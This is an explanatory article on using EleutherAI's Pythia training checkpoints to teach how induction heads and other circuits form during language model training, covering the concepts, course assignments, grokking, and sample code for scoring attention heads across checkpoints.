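# Using Pythia's training checkpoints to teach how language model internals develop

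## The Pythia suite and the concepts the exercises use

Pythia is a family of small, openly available language models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. For each model, EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training, from the untrained network to the finished one. Teachers of interpretability, the study of how a neural network arrives at its output, have built exercises on these checkpoints. A student loads several checkpoints of one model, runs the same measurement on each, and plots the results against the amount of training. The Bau Lab recommends Pythia for this in its material for a class at Northeastern University (2026) and asks for 8 to 15 checkpoints spread from early to late in training.

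The code for a first version is short. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, which introduces a library for looking inside language models, runs the exercise on a two-layer model named solu-2l. It loads five copies of the model, saved after roughly 22 million, 200 million, 500 million, 1.6 billion and 21.8 billion tokens of training. The notebook gives each copy a random string of tokens twice in a row and measures how well it predicts the second half. Prediction improves sharply between 200 million and 500 million tokens. Neel Nanda, who wrote the library, calls the test deliberately rough (it uses four random strings), and five points make a coarse curve, but they show roughly when the ability appeared, which the finished model alone could not.

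### Tokens, loss, weights and steps

A token is a piece of text, often a whole word with the space before it. Rarer words are split into several tokens. In the TransformerLens notebook, for example, "tokenized" becomes " token" and "ized". A language model takes a sequence of tokens and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

The next-token loss measures how far off those probabilities were. If the model gave the token that came next a probability *p*, the loss at that position is −ln *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. Two reference values help in reading the solu-2l curve. The random tokens come from a pool of 20,000, so blind guessing gives a loss of ln 20,000, about 9.9. Each random string is 384 tokens long, so guessing among the tokens that have already appeared gives a loss of ln 384, about 5.95. A model that scores well below 5.95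 on the second half must be using the order of the earlier tokens, because knowing only which tokens occurred would not get the loss that low.

Weights are the adjustable numbers the model uses to compute its probabilities. The 70M model, the smallest of the original Pythia sizes, has 70,426,624 of them. They start out random. In one training step, the model processes a batch of text, the training program computes the loss, and an optimiser (a rule for adjusting weights) moves every weight slightly in a direction that should lower the loss. Each later step does the same with a different batch. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a given step, and the final weights are those at the end of the run.

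A training program uses a random-number generator to choose the model's initial weights and the order of the training data. The seed is the number that starts the generator, so the same seed reproduces the same choices. The main Pythia models use seed 1234, and EleutherAI later also trained the smaller sizes with other seeds.

### Attention heads, and two that work as a pair

Pythia models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Within a layer, attention heads are the parts that move information from one position to another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, write the action of one head in a form that separates its two jobs:

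output at position *i* = W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_V xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the vector at position *j*, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of position *i*'s attention that goes to position *j*. Each position's shares add up to 1, and a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A determines where the information comes from, while two weight matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what the head copies and in what form it arrives. A picture of A, with a row for each position and a column for each position it can attend to, is called an attention pattern, and much of the students' work consists of measuring these patterns.

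The exercises use two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head attends to the token before the current one. An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and raises the predicted probability of that token. For example, after "... A B ... A" it raises the probability of B.

Take a news article about Michael Jordan, the TransformerLens example, in which A is " Michael" and B is " Jordan". The article has named him once, and now the word " Michael" comes up again. The steps are these:

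1. At the first " Jordan", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one place back and adds to the vector there the information that the preceding token was " Michael".
2. At the second " Michael", an induction head in a later layer searches for a position whose vector carries the information "preceded by Michael". It finds " Jordan".
3. The induction head copies " Jordan" forward, and the model gives it a higher probability as the next token.

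The mechanism needs two layers. As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, B and the second A share no information at first, so an earlier head has to supply some. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot use each other's output. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones. Both kinds of head are ordinary attention heads that take on their roles through training rather than by design, so it makes sense to ask when in training this happens.

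Induction is different from memory for word pairs, though the two are easy to confuse. A transformer with no attention layers can learn that "Barack" tends to precede "Obama", because that pattern holds across the training data and can be stored in the weights. Induction works even for pairs that did not appear in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't help. The head must show prefix matching (it attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token) and copying (its output raises the score of the token it attends to).

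The induction score measures the first of these. When a random sequence of 50 tokens is repeated, the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence is always 49 positions back. A head's induction score, also called its prefix-matching score, is the average attention it gives to that position, between 0 and 1. A high score shows where the head attends, but not whether it also copies the token there, which requires a separate check.

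### The models and their training data

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights). In November 2023, EleutherAI added 14M and 31M models because researchers asked for smaller ones with the same training set-up. The figures below come from EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M* model card, except the total number of heads, which is layers times heads per layer.

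| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Non-embedding parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 6 | 4 | 24 | 1,189,888 |
| 31M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 4,739,072 |
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 18,915,328 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 144 | 85,056,000 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 302,311,424 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 128 | 805,736,448 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 | 1,208,602,624 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 2,517,652,480 |
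| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 6,444,163,072 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 | 11,327,027,200 |

The last column leaves out the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores. In the 14M model, those tables contain more than nine tenths of the parameters. Biderman and colleagues recommend measuring model size by the non-embedding count for most purposes. The 1B model has a third as many heads as the 410M model, so a raw count of induction heads is a poor way to compare the two.

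The training text is the Pile, an 825 GiB collection of English that EleutherAI assembled from 22 sources, including academic papers, web pages, books, computer code and emails. Biderman and colleagues trained every original size twice, once on the unmodified Pile and once on a version with near-duplicate documents removed. Models trained on the second version have `-deduped` at the end of their names, so `pythia-70m-deduped` is the counterpart of the standard `pythia-70m`.

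Every run lasts 143,000 steps. Each step uses a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, so a full run processes 299,892,736,000 tokens, about 300 billion. The standard Pile contains 334 billion tokens with this tokenizer, so the standard models never reach the end of it. The deduplicated Pile contains only 207 billion, so students who work with a "deduped" model should know that it starts a second pass through the data at around step 98,700.

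All the original sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, so by step 1,000 the 70M and 12B models have processed the same 2.1 billion tokens. EleutherAI supplies a tool that prints the contents of any batch. Differences in text therefore cannot explain a difference between two sizes at the same step, but differences in training setup can. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, ranges from 0.001 for the 70M model to 0.00012 for the two largest. Pythia Paths, an unsigned note from 2026, reports that the initial weights of the 6.9B and 12B models were also drawn in a different way from those of the other models.

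### The checkpoint schedule

Each run has 154 checkpoints: step 0 (the random initial weights), steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512, and every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. EleutherAI added the checkpoints before step 1,000 in the retrained version of the suite, released in April 2023, and every exercise on the first two billion tokens needs them.

To convert a step into tokens, multiply by 2,097,152.

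| Step | Tokens processed | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1,073,741,824 (1.07 billion) | 0.36% |
| 1,000 | 2,097,152,000 (2.10 billion) | 0.70% |
| 2,000 | 4,194,304,000 (4.19 billion) | 1.4% |
| 3,000 | 6,291,456,000 (6.29 billion) | 2.1% |
| 10,000 | 20,971,520,000 (20.97 billion) | 7.0% |
| 143,000 | 299,892,736,000 (299.89 billion) | 100% |

The conversion matters because the number of tokens in a step depends on the batch size, which varies between projects. Many researchers also report training in tokens. The improvement in solu-2l between 200 million and 500 million tokens would fall between about steps 95 and 240 in Pythia, although a different model trained on different text may not change at the same point.

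Eleven of the 154 checkpoints fall in the first 0.36 percent of the run. On a linear axis they crowd together at the left edge of the plot, so students normally plot training steps on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same width. Step 0 can't be placed on a logarithmic axis and has to be marked separately. The early checkpoints look evenly spaced on this axis even though the number of steps between them varies widely. The first two are one step apart, while those at steps 512 and 1,000 are 488 steps apart, and the saved weights don't show what happened in between.

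### Loading a checkpoint

EleutherAI keeps the models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and stores each checkpoint as a separate branch of the model's page. The branch name is the word "step" followed by the number. In Hugging Face's Transformers library for Python, the argument `revision` selects the branch:

```python
from transformers import GPTNeoXForCausalLM

for step in [0, 128, 512, 1000, 2000, 10000, 143000]:
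    model = GPTNeoXForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
        "EleutherAI/pythia-70m", revision=f"step{step}")
    # run the same measurement on this model and store the result
```

Without `revision`, the library loads the `main` branch, which is the same model as `step143000` according to EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* card. A student who forgets the argument therefore loads the final weights on every pass through the loop, and the resulting plot is a flat line. The step also has to be one that EleutherAI saved. The Bau Lab's sample list of steps begins with 100 and 300, but no Pythia run has checkpoints at those steps. The nearest saved checkpoints are at 128 and 256.

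TransformerLens has its own loader, which can select a checkpoint in two ways, according to the *transformer_lens.loading_from_pretrained module* documentation. `checkpoint_index` is the checkpoint's place in the list, counting from 0, and `checkpoint_value` is its step or token number. A helper function, `get_checkpoint_labels`, returns the list for a given model, which is useful to check before choosing an index. EleutherAI's model cards call `step3000` the third checkpoint, but they count only the thousand-step series. In the full schedule it is the fourteenth, with index 13.

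### Why EleutherAI built the suite

Biderman and colleagues wanted to study how language models develop during training and how that development changes with model size. In 2023, they found that no existing family of models met all three of their requirements: public models trained on public data, intermediate checkpoints that a researcher can match to the exact data processed up to that point, and a consistent design across sizes. Using the model with the fewest checkpoints in each family, they counted 30 for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for OPT, while GPT-2 had only the finished model.

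Pythia's developers chose consistency over performance when the two conflicted. For instance, they used the same batch size of about two million tokens for every model, although the usual advice for models under a billion parameters was a batch four to eight times smaller. They expected such choices to hurt the small models' performance and were surprised when Pythia matched OPT models of equal size. Other groups have since released models with many checkpoints. Ecosyste.ms's copy of EleutherAI's project page lists Amber and K2-65B from LLM360, OLMo from AI2 and BlackMamba from Zyphra among the projects that Pythia inspired.

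Pythia is not a good model to talk to. EleutherAI states that the suite is not for deployment, and it never trained the models to follow instructions. The 70M model scores 25.9 percent on MMLU, a four-choice exam on which guessing yields 25 percent, and 0.3 percent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The suite is still useful for research. Induction heads need at least two layers, and the smallest Pythia model has six, so even that model is large enough for studying them.

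## Courses and assignments that use training checkpoints

The most detailed Pythia assignment comes from Neural Mechanics, a course that David Bau teaches at Northeastern University. According to the course page, each team in the spring 2026 class has a doctoral student from outside computer science, one or more computer science or machine learning students, and a mentor from the Bau Lab. The team picks a concept from the doctoral student's field and tries to write a publishable paper on how language models encode it. In class, Bau (2026) gave uncertainty, power relationships and political leanings as examples.

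Through week 8, the teams study their concept in a fully trained model. In the week 9 handout, the Bau Lab also asks them when in training the concept's circuit formed. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one task, as a previous-token head and an induction head do.

### The week 9 project

Students can get their checkpoints in three ways. The Bau Lab recommends Pythia, which EleutherAI has already trained, so students don't have to train a model themselves, but they can study only the checkpoints EleutherAI saved. They can also fine-tune a finished model such as GPT-2 on text rich in the concept they are studying, saving checkpoints at regular intervals. Or they can train a small model from scratch on a simplified task, such as a two-layer transformer, which gives them full control over the training and lets them repeat the run with several seeds.

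These options suit different questions. A fine-tuning project starts from a model that may already contain the circuit. In *200 COP in MI Analysing Training Dynamics*, a list of open research problems, Neel Nanda hypothesizes that fine-tuning mostly rewires, strengthens or weakens existing circuits and builds few new ones. If he is right, such a project shows how a circuit is adjusted but shows little about how it formed. Training a small model from scratch lets students watch a circuit form, but for a simplified task. Pythia lets them watch one form in a model that learned from ordinary text, which seems a better reason to choose it than the cost.

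The 8 to 15 checkpoints required for the lab should include at least one from before the circuit appears and one from after. Students can't know in advance which those are, so it makes sense to start with a few checkpoints spread across the whole run, then choose the rest from where the curve changes.

At each checkpoint students repeat four measurements from earlier weeks:

- A probe is a simple classifier that tries to detect the concept from the model's internal vectors. Its accuracy shows whether the information is there in an easily readable form.
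- Ablation switches off a component. The drop in performance shows how much the model depends on that component.
- The logit lens sends a vector from a middle layer straight to the model's output stage. It shows which token the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing.
- Path patching takes the signal that one component sends to another on one input and substitutes it during a run on a different input. If the prediction changes, the connection between the two components matters.

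The four curves may not rise together. A probe may detect a concept at a checkpoint where ablation has no effect yet, because a model can contain information that it doesn't use. One student in Bau's class reported finding this in a finished model. A gap between the probing and ablation curves is therefore worth reporting and doesn't indicate a mistake.

Students hand in a notebook and its plots of probe accuracy and ablation effect against training step, with any sudden changes marked. They also report when the circuit forms, whether it forms suddenly, in what order its parts appear, and whether the model improves at the task at the same time. They then explain why the circuit forms when it does and discuss whether an older mechanism competed with it.

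Measurements from one training run can show when a circuit formed, but not why it formed then. The Bau Lab tells students that training dynamics reveal whether a circuit is a "natural" solution that forms reliably or an accident of one model's initialisation. Checking whether a circuit forms reliably requires runs with different seeds, so one Pythia run isn't enough. Timing also doesn't show that an ability depends on a circuit, although the lab calls a circuit "likely necessary" if it appears at the same time as the ability.

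### The pun exercise

The handout also contains an hour-long class exercise on when a model learns to handle puns. It uses OLMo, AI2's family of open models, instead of Pythia. Students access the OLMo checkpoints through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that runs the models on remote computers. Bau had the class set up NDIF access keys in January (*Neural Mechanics Week 1*, 2026).

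The exercise goes as follows:

1. Students choose 8 to 10 checkpoints. The lab suggests steps 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000, then 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000, then 500,000, one million and the final model. They load 10 to 15 puns that they collected earlier in the term.
2. At each checkpoint they give the model unfinished puns and record its five likeliest next tokens. For "I used to be a banker, but I lost", the right answer is "interest".
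3. They run the probe that they trained in week 6 to separate puns from other sentences, and note when its accuracy passes 70 percent and 90 percent.
4. They apply the logit lens to one pun at an early, a middle and a late checkpoint, to see whether the punchline shows up at earlier layers as training goes on.
5. They plot the results against training step. They also repeat the completion test with example puns in the prompt, and check whether the examples start to help at about the time induction heads form.

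The class then has to decide whether understanding puns is a distinct ability that appears at a particular point in training, or improves gradually with everything else the model learns about language.

The completion test can easily mislead. In the banker example, "lost interest" is an ordinary English phrase, so a model could produce "interest" without connecting it to banking. Students could check this by replacing "banker" with "baker" and comparing the probability of "interest" in the two sentences. Only the difference between the two probabilities relates to the pun, and a model that has memorised a well-known joke could also produce that difference.

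The test set is also small. With 10 to 15 puns, one more correct completion raises accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points, so the curve can jump when the model has barely changed. The probe is also tested on too few items. With ten puns and ten ordinary sentences, blind guessing scores 70 percent or better about 6 percent of the time, so over eight or more checkpoints the probe could plausibly reach 70 percent by luck. Students already record probabilities in step 2, and plotting those would give a smoother and more informative curve than counting right answers.

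Students built the week 6 probe for a finished model, so if they reuse it at every checkpoint, it can also fail on an early one just because the model encoded the information differently then. Training a new probe at each checkpoint would avoid this, if students test it on sentences they did not use to train it.

### What Bau taught in the session

The handout is good evidence of what the lab designed, but it is unclear how many students did any of this. The schedule on Northeastern University's course page lists the week 9 assignment as "scale or diversity experiments". In the recording of the session on 17 March, Bau lectures for most of an hour and a half, and the pun exercise doesn't come up. For homework, he asks students to bring text prompts for a workshop the following week.

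About half of the lecture was on training dynamics, and most of that was on grokking, in which a model memorises its training examples early and learns to handle new ones only much later. The usual demonstration is a small transformer that learns addition modulo 113, which is the remainder after dividing a sum by 113. Researchers train it on some of the possible pairs of numbers and hold back the rest. It soon gets the training pairs right but fails on the others. If they keep training for up to a thousand times longer, it gets the others right too.

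Nanda and his collaborators analysed a model that had reached this stage and found that it adds by combining sine and cosine waves of a few frequencies. Bau gave the class a way to picture this. The model represents each of the 113 numbers as a vector. Plotting one entry of that vector for every number in turn produces a line that looks like noise while the model is still memorising. After grokking, a few clean waves stand out.

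The researchers then removed those frequencies from the model at earlier points in training. This did little harm early on, but later the model could not solve the problem without them. Nanda describes three phases: the model memorises, then slowly builds the general method, and finally clears away what it had memorised. Accuracy on new pairs jumps only in the last phase, after the general method has been forming for a long time. Someone who looked only at accuracy would think the mechanism began to form much later than it did.

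In the handout, the Bau Lab also claims that Nanda's team could predict when grokking would occur, but Nanda himself lists that prediction as an unsolved problem. He had some success with a measure calculated from all the checkpoints, but had found no way to predict grokking without using later ones. His team also identified which frequencies to track by studying the finished model. Students can use these measures to reconstruct what happened during training, but forecasting it remains an open question.

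For the class projects, Bau recommended a simpler method. A team that understands one of its model's strategies should pick out the examples that only this strategy can solve, then plot how well earlier checkpoints do on them. His example was a study by his student Eric Todd, who sorted algebra problems by the strategy that solves them, such as copying an answer or recognising an element that leaves others unchanged. Averaged over about a dozen training runs, performance on the second kind of problem rose, fell sharply while the model was learning another strategy, and then recovered to nearly 100 percent, so testing only the finished model would miss the dip.

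A student asked what such analyses are good for besides understanding the model. Bau replied that he doesn't specialise in training dynamics, but pointed to practical questions such as how long to train a network and which data to mix in. He said he had seen little research on the data question.

### Open problems as project prompts

Nanda's list is the sixth post in his series *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, abbreviated "COP in MI" in the post's title. He grades each problem from A to D by difficulty. *Analysing Training Dynamics* is a later version of the list, in a table with slightly different numbering, from which people can pick a project.

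The most direct task for a beginner is to reproduce the sudden appearance of induction heads in models with saved checkpoints. Nanda grades it A to B and suggests writing the code for a two-layer attention-only model first; the same code should then work on the others if the model name is changed. Another task, which he grades A, is to look for heads with a recognisable attention pattern, such as attending to the most recent open bracket, and follow them through training.

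Other entries take more work. One concerns indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers have worked out which heads do this in GPT-2, so students can study when each group of heads took on its role. According to the later list, there might not be a phase change to find, so the problem is useful for a student who expects every ability to arrive suddenly. Another entry is about whether the initial weights already determine which two heads will form an induction circuit. Students need a checkpoint from before training to answer this, and Pythia has one at step 0.

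Nanda hypothesizes that a model goes through a great many tiny phase changes, which average out into the smooth improvement seen in the loss. This problem is rated D, the hardest rating, and a class project is unlikely to settle it.

The list also points to several sets of checkpoints besides Pythia:

| Models | Checkpoints per run | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 154 | One main run per model, with extra seeds for the smaller sizes |
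| Stanford's GPT-2 small and medium | 600 | Five per size, each with a different seed |
| Nanda's toy models, one to four layers | About 200 | One per model |
| Two of the toy models, fine-tuned on Wikipedia | 163 | One per model |

The figure of 154 Pythia checkpoints comes from Biderman and colleagues, because Nanda's count of 143 leaves out the eleven before step 1,000. The Stanford models are better for questions about random seeds, and TransformerLens loads their checkpoints with the same `checkpoint_index` argument it uses for Pythia's.

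Nanda advises understanding the final model well before studying its training. Training adds time to an object that already has too many dimensions, and a student who starts there can easily get lost in odd behaviour unrelated to the question. He also doubts that understanding a finished system requires studying its training, and he prioritises the finished system. This is a real objection to spending a week of a course on checkpoints. The best reply, which Nanda gives himself, is that a finished model may contain leftovers from early training that make sense only given its history.

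### ARENA and self-study material

ARENA, a widely used training programme for AI safety researchers, teaches induction heads and training dynamics in separate units. *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, an outside guide, describes the induction-head exercises as work on a model's attention patterns and activations, and does not mention checkpoints. The training dynamics unit covers grokking and modular arithmetic. According to another outside guide, arena-in-12-weeks' *Capstone*, students there learn about progress measures, which are quantities that track a mechanism as it forms even while the headline loss stays flat. ARENA therefore does teach how model internals develop, but on a toy model, and neither guide mentions an exercise with Pythia's checkpoints. *Grokking Modular Addition*, a learner's public notebook, borrows heavily from the grokking unit.

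Modular addition is popular with teachers because the right answer is known. *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks*, an ICLR Blogposts tutorial on analysing saved checkpoints, uses it partly for this reason. It makes sense to try a method on modular addition before using it on Pythia, because a method that misses the obvious change there will probably miss subtler ones.

Students don't need to train the toy model themselves. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* provides two complete runs, one with 200 checkpoints and one with 400, and a browser demonstration. In the smaller run, which uses addition modulo 53, the model gets over 99 percent of its training pairs right by epoch 93 (an epoch is one pass through the training pairs) but doesn't pass 90 percent on new pairs until epoch 1,637. The checkpoints are 100 epochs apart, so they miss nearly all of the memorising but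 show the slow change after it in detail.

Self-study material on induction heads tends to explain that they appear suddenly during training, but then set exercises on a finished model. *Induction Heads* (Tsugrii, 2025) describes this phase change, and its accompanying notebook has readers find the heads, plot their attention and ablate them. A Bau Lab page likewise pairs Olsson and colleagues' account of the phase change with a demonstration of attention patterns. Neither has readers check the claim about training, although they could test a rough version of it by loading a few Pythia checkpoints.

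*Language Model Builder* instead has learners train a small language model on their own Mac, compare its checkpoints and write a lab report. They see the whole training process, but their model doesn't come in Pythia's range of sizes, and there is no published research on it to check results against.

Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* is a good example for a student who wants a small Pythia project to imitate, although Conjecture wrote it as research, not coursework. It plots the overall distribution of weights, activations and gradients across Pythia's checkpoints and does not examine individual circuits. (The optimiser uses gradients to determine which way to move each weight.) A beginner could repeat the part on weights without knowing how to find an attention head.

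### Evidence on what students learn

No one appears to have published a measurement of what students learn from any of these checkpoint exercises. The closest thing is a study under way at Northeastern, which students can volunteer for, of the course's learning outcomes. It covers the whole course, so even a clearly positive result would not show that the week on training dynamics made a difference. Bau also told the class that researchers were studying them and would run a workshop to get their feedback on research tools.

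Student accounts are rare and informal. *Find the induction heads in GPT-2* is one student's account of spending about eight hours on an exercise from Jacob Hilton's *Deep Learning Curriculum*, mostly using ARENA's material. He reports learning what an induction head is, how to reverse-engineer a model's behaviour, and how to find the heads from their attention patterns and their effect on the output. He learned all of this from final weights. This single report suggests that checkpoints aren't needed to teach the mechanism itself, and that a test of their value should measure something else. For example, a teacher could give two groups the same induction-head exercise, one with only the finished model and the other with ten checkpoints as well, and then ask both to interpret an unfamiliar training curve.

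## Tracking induction heads from checkpoint to checkpoint

In the central exercise, students track every attention head in a Pythia model through training to find out when some of them become induction heads. They give each checkpoint the same random string of tokens, written out twice. They then record how closely each head's attention matches the pattern of an induction head and that of a previous-token head, and how much better the model predicts the string the second time.

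### Building the test sequence

Students draw 50 different tokens at random, write the string twice, and put the model's start-of-text token in front. If the start token is position 0, the first copy fills positions 1 to 50 and the second fills positions 51 to 100. Ten strings is a reasonable number, since Olsson and colleagues averaged each head score over ten examples. The strings have to stay the same at every checkpoint so that any change in the scores comes from the weights.

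Testing on random tokens rules out knowledge of English as an explanation. Olsson and colleagues also wanted to exclude a simpler kind of copying head, which attends to any earlier token that would fit somewhere in the next stretch of text. On English, this behavior can resemble induction.

Other details vary between projects. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) uses 50 unique tokens and excludes the most frequent 4 percent and least frequent 4 percent of the vocabulary. Using unique tokens guarantees that each has exactly one earlier copy. This makes little difference, since only about 3 percent of 50-token strings drawn with replacement from 40,000 tokens would contain a duplicate, but it is easy to do. Including the start token matters more. Olsson and colleagues left it out of one of their tests by mistake, and some heads that did prefix matching on real text got unusually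 low scores.

### Scoring the heads

Take position 60, which holds the tenth token of the string. The same token also stands at position 10, and the token that followed it there is at position 11, which is 49 places back. An induction head at position 60 should therefore attend to position 11. For any position *i* in the second copy the target is *i* − 49, and the induction score is the average attention to that target:

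induction score = (1/50) · Σ A(*i*, *i* − 49), summed over *i* = 51 to 100

Here A is the head's attention pattern, and students average the result over their ten strings.

A score of 1 means that the head puts all its attention on the target every time. A head with no preference would spread its attention evenly. Position 51 can attend to 52 positions, counting itself and the start token, so the target would get 1/52, or 0.019. Position 100 can attend to 101 positions, so its target would get 0.0099. The average over all 50 positions is about 0.014, and heads in an untrained model should score close to that.

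A head can also score below 0.014 if its attention goes elsewhere, as it does for many heads in a finished model. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, classified 57.8 percent of the heads in the final Pythia 1B as attending mostly to the first token. Middling scores are ambiguous because a head at 0.5 may give half its attention to the target every time, or all of it half the time, so it's worth looking at the attention pattern itself.

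The offset is easy to get wrong. The Bau Lab's page on induction heads defines the score as attention to the tokens that *preceded* the same token in earlier repeats. Taken literally, that means position *i* − 51, where a perfect induction head would score zero. Olsson and colleagues reworded their definition in a similar way in September 2022, but their example, in which a head finds an earlier A and attends to the B after it, shows that the target is *i* − 49.

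The previous-token score is the average of A(*i*, *i* − 1). Over the same 50 positions, evenly spread attention again gives about 0.014. If students average over both copies instead, that baseline rises to about 0.042, because positions near the start have few places to attend to. Either choice works as long as students use the same one at every checkpoint.

### Measuring whether the model benefits

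The third measurement is the average loss on the second copy minus the average loss on the first. It starts near zero and becomes negative when the model begins to use the repetition. The average for the second copy should exclude its first token, since nothing before that token indicates that the string is about to start again. The average for the first copy should exclude the same token so that both averages cover the same 49 tokens.

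Students should plot the two losses separately as well as the difference, because both change during training. The reference values are calculated as in the solu-2l test. Blind guessing over the 50,304 rows of Pythia-70M's vocabulary table gives a loss of about 10.8, and guessing among the string's 50 tokens gives about 3.9, which is the value to beat on the second copy. A trained model usually does worse than blind guessing on random tokens, because it has learned to expect common words. The first-copy loss can therefore rise during training, which makes the difference look better even if the second-copy loss hasn't changed.

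The following code makes all three measurements with TransformerLens:

```python
import torch
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
torch.manual_seed(0)
n, batch = 50, 10
string = torch.stack([torch.randperm(40000)[:n] + 1000 for _ in range(batch)])
query = torch.arange(n + 1, 2 * n + 1)          # positions 51 to 100
steps = [0, 128, 256, 512, 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000, 8000, 16000, 64000, 143000]
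results = {}

for step in steps:
    model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("pythia-70m", checkpoint_value=step)
    start = torch.full((batch, 1), model.tokenizer.bos_token_id)
    tokens = torch.cat([start, string, string], dim=1).to(model.cfg.device)
    logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)

    induction, previous = [], []
    for layer in range(model.cfg.n_layers):
        A = cache["pattern", layer]             # batch, head, query, key
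        induction.append(A[:, :, query, query - (n - 1)].mean(dim=(0, 2)))
        previous.append(A[:, :, query, query - 1].mean(dim=(0, 2)))

    loss = model.loss_fn(logits, tokens, per_token=True)
    first, second = loss[:, 1:n].mean(), loss[:, n + 1:].mean()
    results[step] = (torch.stack(induction), torch.stack(previous), first, second)
```

Token numbers in Pythia's vocabulary roughly follow frequency, so drawing from 1,000 to 40,999 leaves out the most common and rarest tokens. A simple control is to also score a wrong offset, such as *i* − 30. If that score rises along with the induction score, there is probably a mistake in the code. Xu ran a similar control on Pythia 1B, measuring attention to randomly chosen positions at five checkpoints from step 1,000 on. The 99th percentile of this background attention was between 1.45 and 2.08 times the baseline at all five, so Xu could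 use the same threshold throughout.

### Attention to a token does not show that the head copies it

Heads with similar induction scores can differ widely in how much they copy. Olsson and colleagues give three examples from their 13-billion-parameter model:

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats text literally | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Helps translate between languages | 0.85 | 0.20 |
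| Matches more abstract patterns | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head matches the attention pattern of an induction head more closely than the text-repeating head does, but its copying score is less than a quarter as high.

One way for students to check copying is to take the head's output at position *i*, multiply it by the matrix that turns vectors into token scores, subtract the mean over the vocabulary, and read off the score of the token the head should be copying. If the score is positive, the head directly raises that token's probability. This check misses anything later layers do with the output. Olsson and colleagues give this as the reason the translation head often doesn't raise the right word's probability by itself.

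The other method uses only the weights. Students combine W_V and W_O with the model's input and output tables into one matrix that shows how attending to any token affects the score of every token. They then divide the sum of its eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. A result near 1 means that attending to a token tends to raise that token's own score. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that this ratio agreed well with their measurements of copying on test sequences.

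*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) and *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) skip the copying check and treat a high prefix-matching score as sufficient to identify an induction head. Both rely on earlier work by Bansal and colleagues, who removed heads in order of copying score, lowest first. The model's total copying capacity fell almost steadily from the start, which suggests that nearly all heads copy to some extent.

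That is a good reason not to use copying scores to *find* induction heads, but it doesn't show that every head with a high prefix-matching score copies. The evidence also comes from fully trained models, and at an early checkpoint a head may attend to the right token before its output is useful. Students should check whether the top few heads copy, since this takes only a few extra lines of code.

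Comparing scores across papers also takes care. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* repeats its 50 tokens four times instead of twice. Each token in the fourth copy therefore has three earlier targets, and the score depends on whether the code sums or averages the attention to them. The paper reports that about 3 percent of the heads in Llama-3-8B score at least 0.3 and that some reach 0.98.

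A high score also doesn't show how the head finds its target. *Some common confusion about induction heads* distinguishes defining these heads by behaviour, as the scores do, from defining them by mechanism. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism that doesn't need a previous-token head. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the token after it. This requires a model that adds position information to its token vectors. Pythia adds position information only when it computes attention, so the mechanism with a previous-token head is more likely there.

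Induction heads also do more than the score measures. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes replacing an induction head's attention in a two-layer model with a rule that attends to the first token and to exact matches. This recovered about 65 percent of the increase in loss that removing the head would cause. Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10 percent.

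### Choosing checkpoints and plotting the heads

At two bytes per weight, a Pythia-70M checkpoint takes up about 0.14 GB and all 154 take up about 22 GB. The same calculation for larger models shows why a subset is sensible:

| Model | One checkpoint | All 154 checkpoints | The 12 in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.14 GB | 22 GB | 1.7 GB |
| 160M | 0.32 GB | 50 GB | 3.9 GB |
| 410M | 0.81 GB | 125 GB | 9.7 GB |
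| 1B | 2.0 GB | 312 GB | 24 GB |

The sizes in the table are estimates for the weights alone, and the actual downloads may be larger. Students who are short of disk space can delete each checkpoint after measuring it, since the scores take up almost no space. Running the model takes about twice the memory listed in the table, because early checkpoints need 32-bit numbers. Xu found that at 16 bits, some attention values in the nearly untrained Pythia 1B were too small to represent, which made the ratios calculated from them meaningless.

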